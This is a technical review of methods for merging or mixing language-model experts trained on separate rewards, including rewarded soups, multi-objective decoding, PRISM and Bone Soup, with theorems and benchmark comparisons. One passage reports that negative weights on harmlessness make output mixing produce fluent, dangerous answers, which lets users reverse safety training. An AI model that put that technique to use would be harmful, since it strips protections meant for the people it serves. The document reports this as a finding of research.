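There is an exact exception when fine-tuning changes only a language model's last layer. This layer is usually a matrix that multiplies a vector of internal features to produce logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Because the experts share all earlier layers, they compute the same features for a given text. Averaging their matrices therefore averages their logits, and λ = μ is the right choice at each token. As Shi and colleagues point out, the merge is then equivalent to mixing the experts' outputs directly.

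### A theorem against a general guarantee

Rame and colleagues' Hypothesis 2 implies that for every μ, some linear merge of the experts is the best model. Shi and colleagues test this implication. Their theorem concerns f-divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and include the usual KL penalty.

For every f-divergence that meets one of three conditions, the claim is false for at least one combination of answers, rewards, penalty strength β, reference policy, neural network and preference weights μ. One condition is that the penalty is the KL divergence. The other two cover penalties that allow an answer's probability to reach zero, and smooth penalties that prevent this and satisfy a further technical requirement.

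The proof for the KL penalty uses three answers and three objectives. Reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the others. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, so expert i needs a logit of 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other two. In expert i's two-layer network, the ith entry of the first layer and the ith diagonal entry of the second are 1, and all other entries are 0. Its logit for answer i is the product of these two entries.

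In a merge, both entries shrink to λᵢ, so the logits are

(λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²).

A user with μ = (0, 1/3, 2/3) needs logits of (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3). Any constant t will do, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Matching the two sets of logits requires

λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = √t + √(t + 1/3) + √(t + 2/3).

Squares cannot be negative, so t is at least 0 and the right-hand side is at least 1.39. But the coefficients must sum to 1, so no merge works.

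The theorem needs only some gap, and in this example the gap is small.

| Model | Probabilities of the three answers | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 23%, 32%, 45% | 0 |
| Best merge, λ ≈ (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 27%, 29%, 44% | 0.004 |
| Merge with λ = μ | 27%, 30%, 42% | 0.005 |
| Starting model | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.037 |
| Expert 3 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 0.039 |

The best merge achieves about 88% of the optimum's gain over the starting model. The failure also depends on requiring the coefficients to sum to 1. If all parameters start at zero, which gives the uniform reference policy, adding the task vectors with coefficients (0, 0.58, 0.82) reaches the optimum exactly.

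For some penalties other than KL, the proof needs only a single linear layer. The logits are then linear in the parameters, so averaging the parameters produces a geometric mean of the experts. That mean is the best compromise under a KL penalty, but these other penalties require a different kind of average, so the merge fails.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that covers all networks, rewards and preferences. It does not estimate how often or by how much merges of trained language models miss the optimum. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier soups achieved competitive results and conclude that merging lacks a theoretical guarantee. Their claim that the hypothesis fails for "almost all" regularised policies is easy to misread, because the proof gives one failing case for each penalty.

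Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, repeat the theorem and the counterexample. They also present the result as showing that merging methods fail to reach Pareto optimality, and cite four methods, but only one, an early personalised soup, merges parameters. Another retrains a model for each preference vector, and the other two put the preferences in the prompt, so the theorem does not apply to those three.

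### Mixing the experts' outputs

If the optimum averages log-probabilities, a developer can average them directly. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, keeps all the experts separate and combines their predictions as the response is written. At each step, every expert reads the prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token s. MOD selects the token with the highest value of

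Σμᵢ log πᵢ(s | prompt and text so far).

It appends that token to the text, and all the experts continue from there. Changing μ requires no training and no search for λ.

MOD is still an approximation, because the geometric mean formula applies to whole responses and MOD applies it one token at a time. Suppose both experts give U and V a 50% chance each as the first token. After U, they agree completely on the continuation. After V, there are two possible continuations. Expert 1 gives them 90% and 10%, and expert 2 gives them 10% and 90%. MOD also gives U and V a 50% chance each, but the geometric mean over whole responses gives U 62.5%, because every response that starts with V is unlikely according to one of the experts. To account for this, MOD would have to look ahead at every continuation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may degrade performance.

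Imperfect experts add a second source of error. For the whole-response formula, Shi and colleagues bound the loss by 2e^C·L, where L is the largest error in any expert's log-probability for a response and C is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy to each expert. Errors at individual tokens can add up over a long response, so L may be large in practice.

MOD also takes more compute and memory to run than a soup, because computation grows with the number of objectives and all the experts must be in memory. Adapters on a shared base model reduce the memory needed. However, the experts need only share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas parameter averaging cannot combine models of different sizes.

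### How MOD compared with soups

In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, using experts trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They scored responses to 2,000 test prompts with reward models. With the three objectives weighted equally, MOD averaged a reward of 0.44 and the soup with λ = μ averaged 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement they give as their headline figure.

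The percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scales. Adding 1 to every score would change it to 3.6% without changing any model. The same results also include better options for this user.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup, λ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
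| Humour expert alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

A soup with more weight on humour beats MOD for a user with equal preferences, and the humour expert beats both. This is consistent with the theory, because the geometric mean maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and the humour expert may have moved further from the reference policy. But Shi and colleagues could not measure that divergence for MOD, because it selects tokens without defining a policy to sample from. They gave example responses instead, so the comparison covers reward but not the KL penalty.

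Of the ten mixtures tested, MOD had the higher weighted reward in seven and the soup in three. In all ten, the soup scored higher than MOD on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness and humour. At the same μ, then, the soup leans more towards the helpfulness expert than MOD does. A better choice of the soup's coefficients λ could correct at least part of this lean, so some of MOD's advantage probably comes from error in those coefficients.

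Soups did worse in another of their experiments, which used three experts based on Mistral 7B, trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The experts averaged 58.1 over five measures of quality, while their equally weighted soup scored 57.8 and MOD scored 59.5. When training used a different penalty, the 0.5-divergence, the experts averaged 55.8, MOD scored 56.4 and the soup fell to 51.7, below all three experts. A soup that scores below its experts' average violates even Hypothesis 1, so its failure goes beyond missing the best compromise.

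Mixing outputs was also more robust to negative weights on an objective, which reward its opposite. With weights of 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, the soup repeated a single word, while MOD wrote fluent and dangerous answers. Users can therefore set these weights to reverse safety training as well as to ask for more caution.

### Newer methods that compose policies

PRISM, the method of Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trains the policies to work as a mixture from the beginning. It learns one policy for each reward and one negative policy that imitates responses that fail on any of them. The final policy is proportional to

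∏(πₖ⁺)^αₖ / (π⁻)^γ,

where the coefficients satisfy Σαₖ − γ = 1. Dividing by the negative policy lowers the probability of responses that any objective would count as failures. In practice, PRISM takes the same weighted sum of logits at each token as MOD, with a negative weight on π⁻.

All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which one it computes. The network processes the prefixes in parallel, so the delay per token is about that of a single pass, although memory and computation grow with the number of policies. The mixture generates the training responses. When Liang and colleagues instead generated them from each policy separately, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell from 53.5% to 52.5%. Training on the mixture's responses may compensate for some of the token-level error, but they did not test this directly.

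When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained for helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored higher on average than three methods that combine the rewards before each update. It scored 3.41 against 3.26 for the best of these on the Alpaca test set, and 5.61 against 5.57 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The baselines did not include Soups or MOD, so the results support composing policies over mixing rewards but do not show how PRISM compares with merging.

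In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues compare averaging parameters with averaging outputs more directly. A base model writes the response while a second model, the guide, steers its choice of tokens. One kind of guide scores a token by log(πᵢ/π_ref), the amount by which training on reward i raised the token's log-probability. With several objectives, a developer can average these scores, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, or merge the experts' parameters, as in a rewarded soup, and compute a single score from the merged model.

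Merging the guides' parameters and averaging their outputs produced nearly identical fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar fronts for helpfulness and humour. For summary quality and faithfulness, the merged guide was better. The merged guides were also at least as controllable in every case. In these experiments, merging the parameters kept nearly all the benefit of averaging the outputs and needed only one expert-sized guide. However, the guides only steered another model, which is less demanding than writing the whole response.

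## How large is the shortfall in trained models, and when is there none?

In the two-parameter example, a formula gives the best possible model for every user. Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, so a developer who wants to know what a merge loses has to compare three models at the same preference weights μ:

- the merge with λ = μ
- the merge with the best λ that a sweep can find
- a model trained directly on the μ-weighted reward, with the same starting model, data and algorithm as the experts

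The best merge's score minus the score at λ = μ estimates the coefficient error, and the directly trained model's score minus the best merge's score estimates the span error. In the two-parameter example, the merge at λ = μ scores −3.5, the best merge −2.857 and the directly trained model −2.6. The sweep and the final comparison should use different prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

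The estimate of span error also depends on the quality of the retraining run, which gives only a lower bound on what is attainable. If the run in the example stopped early at −2.9, the best merge would score about 0.04 higher and the results would show no span error, even though the optimum is still −2.6. If the retrained model instead gets more steps or more careful tuning than the experts did, the gap includes the benefit of that extra effort and overstates the span error.

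Weak retraining runs are likely because retraining takes a lot of compute. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model only once for each of 53 preference vectors across three tasks. This took 929 GPU-hours on top of a short supervised stage, while training all the experts took 152 in total. Checking for weak runs takes little compute. At its own μ, a well-trained model should not lose to a model trained for a different μ, and it should certainly not score worse on both objectives.

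### Soups that match retraining

The best-known evidence that linear mixing works comes from Rame and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned Llama 7B to summarise text, using one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the soup's front with that of models retrained at several values of μ by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The soup's area was larger than the retrained models' on Reuters news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly smaller on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). In image captioning, both areas were 0.140.

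The soup's area on Reuters is 8% larger, but the percentage depends on where the ideal point lies. Both fronts end at the same two experts, so moving the ideal point outwards adds the same area to each. If the move added 1, the areas would be 1.367 and 1.340, a difference of 2%.

In the captioning experiment, both λ = μ and a λ chosen on validation data came close to optimal. This experiment is the closest to a full three-way comparison because it also includes a set of retrained models. For several other tasks, Rame and colleagues retrained only at equal weights. The retrained model was slightly better than the soup at making a simulated humanoid walk, but the soup was better at generating images.

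The image result shows why a win over retraining needs checking. The two rewards were models of aesthetic taste, one trained on photographs and the other on a mixture that included manga. Merges that gave the manga expert a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 scored higher than the photograph expert alone, even on the photograph reward, so the photograph expert had not reached the maximum of its own reward. It was trained by fine-tuning a tenth of the parameters on the higher-reward half of 10,000 generated images. If the retrained models were equally far from their maxima, beating them is weak evidence that a merge is close to the best compromise.

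A tie between averaging and retraining can also be uninformative, because neither may have improved the model. In another experiment, a model had to locate the object that a phrase describes, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Retraining on all three rewards and averaging the three experts with equal weights both produced a model about as good as the starting one.

Even so, these experiments give a good practical reason to merge. When results were averaged over users with evenly spread preferences, retraining needed many more than two runs to match a soup of two experts. A soup can therefore be slightly worse than retraining at every μ and still serve a population better for the same money.

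### A frontier between slow and wrong programs

More recent support comes from reinforcement learning on programming problems. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) varied how strictly the reward tested a program. Under threshold k, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ, and 0 otherwise, so small values of k let slow, brute-force programs through. The team trained separate models for k from 2 to 6, plus one whose programs had to pass every test, all from the same supervised checkpoint. They ran this sweep at 32 billion parameters in three settings (plain reasoning, reasoning with a Python tool, and work in a terminal) and at 7 billion parameters in plain reasoning.

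On hard problems, stricter tests barely changed the share that the models solved, but they did change how the models failed. Models trained on loose tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while models trained on strict tests wrote more programs that gave wrong answers. When Zheng and colleagues averaged a loosely trained model with a strictly trained one, the merged models followed the same frontier as the separately trained models, so two training runs reproduced what had otherwise taken a whole sweep.

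This frontier is easier to recover than most because it is almost straight. Every program is correct, over its resource limits, wrong or unreadable. If the correct and unreadable shares stay constant, any decrease in one of the other two shares must be matched by an equal increase in the other. So any merge that keeps the solve rate lands on the frontier, which doesn't curve outward between the endpoints. The experiment does show that the solve rate doesn't collapse between the endpoints and that the failures shift smoothly.

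The line even continued past the models at its ends. With a coefficient of α on the strict model and 1 − α on the loose one, the solve rate stayed nearly flat for α from −0.5 to 1.5. Further out, the models ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, and the 7B model had a narrower safe range than the 32B model. At α = 2, the merged model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 medium and hard problems both solved, although extrapolating this far can also produce more wrong answers.

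Even where the average score was flat, the set of problems the models solved changed substantially with α. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solvable at every α, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some values. Two merges with the same average score can therefore differ in whether they solve a particular problem.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure comes from a simulated running robot. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for each of two scripted teachers, A and B, who weighted speed and energy use at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Both policies started from the same parameters. Here λ is the coefficient on teacher B's policy, and returns are averaged over five seeds.

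| λ | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

For both teachers, the equal merge earns about a third of the return that the merges at λ = 0.2 and 0.8 earn. The quadratic model cannot produce this dip because its rewards curve downward everywhere, whereas here the returns fall and then rise again along the line between the experts. Conflict between the teachers can't explain the dip either, because their returns rise and fall together. Choosing a better λ would help only by moving the merge closer to one of the experts.

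The merges at 0.2 and 0.8 may also be poor. Adikari and colleagues scored compromises with a welfare measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. The merge at 0.8 scores about 1,840 on this measure, while the best policy in a set trained for different trade-offs reached 4,886. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from the best of several policies during training, but the difference is large.

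A likely cause is that these policies did not start from a capable pre-trained model. Rame and colleagues warned in 2023 that experts trained from scratch do not stay linearly connected. Their own walking policies, which started from shared pre-training, merged without a collapse. Sharing initial parameters may not be enough if the experts still have to learn the whole skill, because two training runs can learn it in incompatible ways.

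A second reported failure is much less convincing. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared low-rank adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, all trained to solve mathematics problems. One method, RIFT, trains the model to imitate worked solutions, weighting each by its reward. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. Along the path from the RIFT adapter to the DPO adapter, the loss on the correct answer rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64. The researchers call this a sharp barrier.

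The figure of 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself, whereas a barrier normally means that the loss between two models is higher than at either end. The DPO model was also the most accurate of the six models compared, at 93.5% on a standard set of school mathematics problems. The others scored 87–88%. The loss measures how readily a model gives the final answer straight after the question, so it penalises a model that first writes out a long solution, as the DPO model did. Without the accuracy of the merges in between, we can't tell whether they had lost any ability.

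The difference in size between the two updates may explain the rising loss more simply. The DPO update was roughly a thirteenth the size of the updates from plain imitation, which RIFT's update closely resembled. Moving from RIFT to DPO therefore mostly removes the RIFT update and brings the model close to the original. The loss might rise in much the same way if the original model replaced DPO as the second endpoint.

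### A merge can differ from direct training without being worse

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested merging on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a version of DPO that puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, and trained the 2023 model Alpaca 7B at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For a weight in between, such as 0.3, they averaged the adapters of the two neighbouring models equally and compared the merge with a model trained directly at that weight.

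On average, the merges differed from the directly trained models by 1.11 points of helpfulness and 1.18 points of harm. Using the nearest trained model instead gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither shortcut reliably matches direct training. However, they measured absolute differences, which count an improvement as an error. The scores are more favourable to merging. In the table, higher helpfulness and lower harm scores are better. The last column applies the target weights to the two scores, with harm counted negatively.

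| Target w | Direct model: helpfulness, harm | Merge: helpfulness, harm | Merge's weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | +2.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | +0.87 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | +1.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | +1.81 |

The merge does better at four targets and about equally well at the fifth. The weighted figures are rough because the two scores have different scales and the training did not maximise them directly. At w = 0.3, though, the merge is better on both scores, so that result does not depend on their scales.

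The direct models also fail the simple check, because three of the five targets are worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness than a neighbour trained for a different preference. The model trained at 0.1 is worse than the one at 0.2, 0.7 is worse than 0.6, and 0.9 is worse than 0.8. With only one seed per model, this could be bad luck or something systematic in the training. Either way, the distance between a merge and its target is little evidence of span error.

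It is more reliable to compare each merge with its neighbours, the two models that went into it. Every merge scores within about 0.3 points of its neighbours' average on helpfulness and about 0.4 on harm. Merging therefore does roughly as well as picking one of the two neighbours at random for each prompt. Scores don't collapse, but they show no sign of the upward curve that makes soups attractive. The curve may be missing partly because Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the two factors of each adapter separately, which introduces the cross terms described earlier.

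The experiment also doesn't test the full distance between two single-objective experts. Most of the models it merges were already trained on both objectives, like the experts in Bone Soups, and their weights differ by only 0.2.

### What an oracle can and cannot measure

Kong and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by setting λ = μ. They built soups of Llama 2 7B experts for three tasks. For every test prompt, they generated answers with many different λ and kept the one with the highest μ-weighted reward. They then compared the average μ-weighted reward of this oracle selection with the average at λ = μ.

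For Beaver, a safety task, the weights below refer to helpfulness and safety. For Summary, they refer to summary quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source.

| Task | μ | λ = μ | Best λ for each prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | (0, 1) | 0.792 | 0.805 | 1.5% |
| Beaver | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.590 | 0.668 | 13.1% |
| Beaver | (1, 0) | 0.684 | 0.728 | 6.4% |
| Summary | (0, 0, 1) | 0.650 | 0.774 | 19.0% |
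| Summary | (0, 1, 0) | 0.736 | 0.803 | 9.1% |
| Summary | (1, 0, 0) | 0.829 | 0.866 | 4.4% |
| Summary | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.600 | 0.749 | 24.7% |

On Beaver, the gain is largest at intermediate weights, as the theory of coefficient error predicts. But the theory also predicts no gain at the corners, where the user cares about only one objective and the λ = μ merge is the expert for that objective. The 19.0% gain at a corner must therefore have another cause.

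One source is coefficient error in the strict sense, where a different λ would serve this user better on average across all prompts. At a corner, this can happen only if the expert is not the best available model for its own objective. Another source, which Kong and colleagues emphasise, is that prompts differ. A harmless question allows more helpfulness and a dangerous one calls for more caution, so a λ that adapts to the prompt can beat any fixed λ.

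The remaining source is noise in the reward. They turned off random sampling, so each λ always gives the same answer to a prompt. But a small change in λ can still change the wording, and a reward model makes different errors on different wordings. Choosing the highest score therefore favours answers the reward model overrates, as well as good answers. Suppose ten values of λ give equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.077 above the average, as large as the whole gain on Beaver at (0.4, 0.6). Errors on similar answers are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller but not zero.

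The gains at the corners give a rough correction for this. If the gain at (0.4, 0.6) on Beaver were the weighted average of the gains at its two corners, it would be 0.025. The actual gain is 0.077, a difference of 0.053, or about 9% of the λ = μ score. The same calculation at the peak on Summary gives about 16%. Coefficient error still doesn't account for all of these differences, because adapting to the prompt probably matters more when a user cares about several objectives.

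The third task is an assistant with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For users who care only about harmlessness and helpfulness, the pair that most often motivates rewarded soups, the gain at each of the four mixed weights is no larger than the weighted average of the corner gains. After this correction, the results show no sign of an extra loss at intermediate weights for that pair.

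The oracle puts an upper bound on coefficient error. Choosing λ separately for each prompt does at least as well as any fixed λ among those tested, so the best fixed λ improves on λ = μ by at most 13.1% at that point on Beaver. Kong and colleagues' scores would also give the best fixed λ directly. Choosing it on half the prompts and testing it on the other half would separate coefficient error from the other two sources.

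Measuring span error requires a comparison with retrained models. On the assistant task, the retrained models covered a wider range of trade-offs than a method that used separate coefficients for each layer. Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of combining fixed experts. However, their retrained models collapsed where harmlessness was high, so this baseline was not strong across the whole range.

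### What predicts a successful merge

Every clear success described here began with a shared model that was already competent. The running robot example shows that sharing a starting model is not enough if that model isn't competent. Pre-training also leaves each expert less to learn, which helps keep the experts close together.

The training method matters, but the angle between two updates doesn't reliably predict whether they will merge well. Nikolich and colleagues trained the same imitation method with two random seeds. The updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet the loss halfway between them was only 0.004 higher. The updates responded to different input directions but wrote to nearly the same output directions. Models trained with plain imitation, RIFT and an offline form of reinforcement learning also connected without a barrier. Nearly perpendicular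 updates are therefore not enough reason to reject a merge without testing it. The penalty used in training can matter more. When Shi and colleagues changed it in 2024, their soup performed worse than all three of its experts.

Conflict between the objectives does not reliably predict the shortfall. The robot's teachers barely disagreed, yet the merge collapsed. In Tsoi and Dönmez's models, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted strongly, but the merges still scored between their neighbours. This fits the quadratic model, in which conflict alone causes no shortfall.

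Conflict between objectives does help predict whether a range of models is necessary at all. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often two objectives favor different responses in the training data. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7% of pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and a single model improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4%, and with the full training data no weight improved both. The measure failed to predict the outcome on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The objectives conflicted on only 16–19% of pairs, yet no model improved both.

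The most direct predictor is the midpoint's score, which requires no training and only one pass over some test prompts. If the midpoint scores below the experts' average on an objective, Hypothesis 1 has failed and a finer sweep is unlikely to be worthwhile. A midpoint that scores well may still have span error, and detecting it requires comparison with a well-trained model at the same μ.

### Limits of the measurements

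Comparisons between fronts depend partly on measurement choices, such as the reference point for hypervolume. Kong and colleagues scaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 and measured hypervolume from −0.1 on every objective. With that reference point and two objectives, a balanced model at (0.6, 0.6) dominates an area of 0.49, and an extreme model at (1, 0) dominates 0.11. Measured from −1, the areas are 2.56 and 2. A reference point near the worst scores thus makes a gap in the middle of the front look much more important than one near the ends.

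The number of models also affects the comparison, because adding a model to a set can raise its hypervolume but never lower it. Merging takes almost no compute, so a soup can have a hundred points where retraining has eleven, and some of the merged models will score well by luck. A fair comparison uses the same number of models for each method, or assigns one model to each μ in advance.

Kong and colleagues ran the soup with three seeds and retraining with only one, so the uncertainty in the span error is unknown. Their study and Tsoi and Dönmez's both used 7B models from 2023. The largest models in any of these experiments were the 32B models in the programming study, and the size of the shortfall in today's leading models is an open question.

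Reward models are imperfect, and most of these studies use them for both training and evaluation. If retraining exploits a flaw in the reward model more fully than merging does, the span error will look larger than it is. Kong and colleagues also had a language model judge some of the Beaver answers, and its judgments largely agreed with the reward models' scores. Tsoi and Dönmez found a more worrying case, in which their UltraFeedback models wrote long, repetitive answers. Blocking the repetition raised the same models' scores, which had mostly been between 0.4 and 0.5, by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict between objectives on that dataset may have come from how the models generated text.

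The programming study largely avoids this problem because it runs each program against tests. But a program that exceeds its time limit might also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave such programs 100 times as long to run, and between 16% and 40% of them passed every test. They used a language model to judge the programs that still ran out of time, and reviewed the disputed cases by hand. Of the original time and memory failures, 5–32% turned out to be wrong answers, and correcting the labels barely moved the frontier.

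## Does it help to train the experts on blended rewards?

A rewarded soup trains each expert on a single objective and handles intermediate preferences by linearly interpolating between the experts' weights. Bone Soup (Xie et al., 2025) instead trains its models on blended rewards, closer to the middle of the preference range, and extrapolates from them to reach the extremes.

### How Bone Soup works

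For two objectives with rewards R₁ and R₂, the developer picks a weight β between 0.5 and 1 and uses reinforcement learning to train two models, which Xie and colleagues call backbones. The first maximises βR₁ + (1 − β)R₂ and the second (1 − β)R₁ + βR₂. With β = 0.6, the helpfulness backbone learns from a reward that is 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness.

The blends form a matrix B with one column per backbone. For two objectives, its rows are

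(β, 1 − β)
(1 − β, β).

For three objectives, with s = (1 − β)/2, they are

(β, s, s)
(s, β, s)
(s, s, β).

This form follows from three rules. Each blend must have one dominant reward, so that the backbones differ enough to give users a real choice. B must be invertible, so that no backbone's blend is redundant. Each blend's shares must sum to 1. Setting β = 1 makes B the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary rewarded soup.

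To serve a user with preference weights μ, the developer looks for the combination of blended rewards that adds up to the user's own weighted reward. This means solving Bλ = μ, so the merging coefficients are λ = B⁻¹μ. For n objectives, this works out as

λᵢ = [(n − 1)μᵢ − (1 − β)] / (nβ − 1).

With β = 0.6 and two objectives, a user with μ = (0.6, 0.4) gets coefficients of (1, 0), which give the first backbone unchanged. A user with μ = (1, 0) gets (3, −2), which gives a model well beyond the first backbone, in the direction away from the second. With three objectives, a user with μ = (1, 0, 0) gets (2, −0.5, −0.5).

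Negative coefficients are common. On the usual grid of 11 preference vectors for two objectives, β = 0.6 gives a negative coefficient for eight of them and β = 0.8 for four. Negative coefficients also magnify flaws in the backbones. If training noise shifts each backbone by a similar, independent random amount, coefficients of (3, −2) multiply that shift by about 3.6, while an equal average multiplies it by 0.7. This magnification is a good reason to avoid β close to 0.5.

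To choose β, Xie and colleagues train backbones at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the full number of steps, then keep the value that gives the highest hypervolume. Testing all three values adds 60% to the compute needed to train a rewarded soup.

There is one more step after merging. If θ̂ is the merged model and θ₀ the starting model, the deployed model is

θ̂ + α(θ̂ − θ₀).

This moves the merged model further from the starting model in the same direction. Xie and colleagues use validation data to choose α from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the merged update grows by 10% to 50%.

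### Blending moves the loss to the ends

In the quadratic example with experts at (1, 1) and (3, −1), β = 0.6 puts the backbones at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Each is the exact optimum for its own blend. Their midpoint is (2, −0.584), very close to the optimum for equal preferences at (2, −0.6). The table gives each method's loss relative to the best possible model, without the final α step.

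| Weight on objective 2 | Rewarded soup, λ = μ | Bone Soup, β = 0.8 | Bone Soup, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A rewarded soup joins the two ends of the curve of best models with a straight line, while Bone Soup draws its line through two interior points. The curve stays close to Bone Soup's line between those points and bends away from it beyond them.

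Blending therefore reduces the loss at intermediate trade-offs and increases it at the extremes, but the average loss falls. Over the 11 usual preference vectors, the average is 0.46 for the rewarded soup, 0.14 for β = 0.6 and 0.08 for β = 0.8.

A better choice of λ could not achieve all of this gain. At equal preferences, the rewarded soup still loses 0.26 with the best possible coefficients, so blending removes span error there as well as coefficient error. At μ = (1, 0), however, blending introduces span error, and even the best point on the β = 0.6 line loses 0.61. The negative coefficient still helps this user, who would otherwise get the first backbone and lose 2.76.

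In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues prove a general version of the result for intermediate weights. It covers two quadratic rewards that each curve equally in every direction, but by different amounts. Bone Soup then beats the rewarded soup with λ = μ whenever the weight on the first objective is within √(2β² − 2β + 1)/2 of one half. For β = 0.6, this interval runs from 0.14 to 0.86, and for any β it covers at least 70% of the range. The theorem gives no guarantee for weights outside the interval.

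Its assumptions also limit what it can show about span error. In this setting the rewarded soup's entire loss is coefficient error, so a soup with well-chosen coefficients would be exact and would beat Bone Soup at nearly every preference.

Another option is to keep the two single-objective experts, train a third model for equal preferences, and merge only the two models on either side of the user's weight. In the quadratic example, this reduces the largest loss from 0.95 to 0.21 and keeps the ends exact. For two objectives, the extra training run takes slightly less compute than the search over three values of β.

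### Results on language models

Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soup with Llama 2 7B on a summarisation task and on an assistant task with two pairs of objectives. They used the smaller T5-large for long-form question answering. Their comparison includes MOD, which mixes the experts' outputs, and Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to follow target rewards written in its prompt. For question answering, they compared Bone Soup with models retrained on weighted rewards. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row.

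| Objectives | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | MOD 1.08, Rewards-in-Context 0.45 |
| Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | MOD 1.09, Rewards-in-Context 0.66 |
| Faithful, preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | MOD 0.62, Rewards-in-Context 1.23 |
| Factual, relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | Retrained 0.27 |
| Complete, relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | Retrained 0.61 |
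| Factual, complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | Retrained 0.16 |

Bone Soup beats the rewarded soup on all six pairs. Its μ-weighted reward, which measures more directly what each user receives, is also higher on all six. In question answering, Bone Soup's front remained better than the rewarded soup's across three random seeds, and GPT-4 preferred Bone Soup's answers when judging factuality and relevance.

Bone Soup leads except on summarisation, where Rewards-in-Context has a higher hypervolume and weighted reward. However, the Rewards-in-Context front has only 6 distinct points, compared with 11 for Bone Soup, and its controllability is 0.82, compared with 1.00.

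The size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured. For the two summary objectives, the hypervolumes in the table imply an 84% improvement over the rewarded soup. When Xie and colleagues re-evaluated the same methods for *Merge and Guide*, on a different hypervolume scale, the improvement was 25%. The gain for helpfulness and harmlessness was more stable, at 17% in the first evaluation and 14% in the second. On that pair, though, the controllability ranking reversed. Bone Soup scored 1.00 and the rewarded soup 0.84 in the first evaluation, but they scored 0.96 and 1.00 in the second.

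The retraining results do not show that Bone Soup reaches the best possible front. In question answering, the retrained models contributed only two or three points to each front while the merges contributed up to 11, and this difference by itself gives the merges an advantage in hypervolume. The ordinary rewarded soup also beats retraining on these figures. The three-objective comparison is more informative about the ordinary rewarded soup, because its front is dominated by the retrained front, and Bone Soup's front dominates both.

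### Do the real fronts get worse at the ends?

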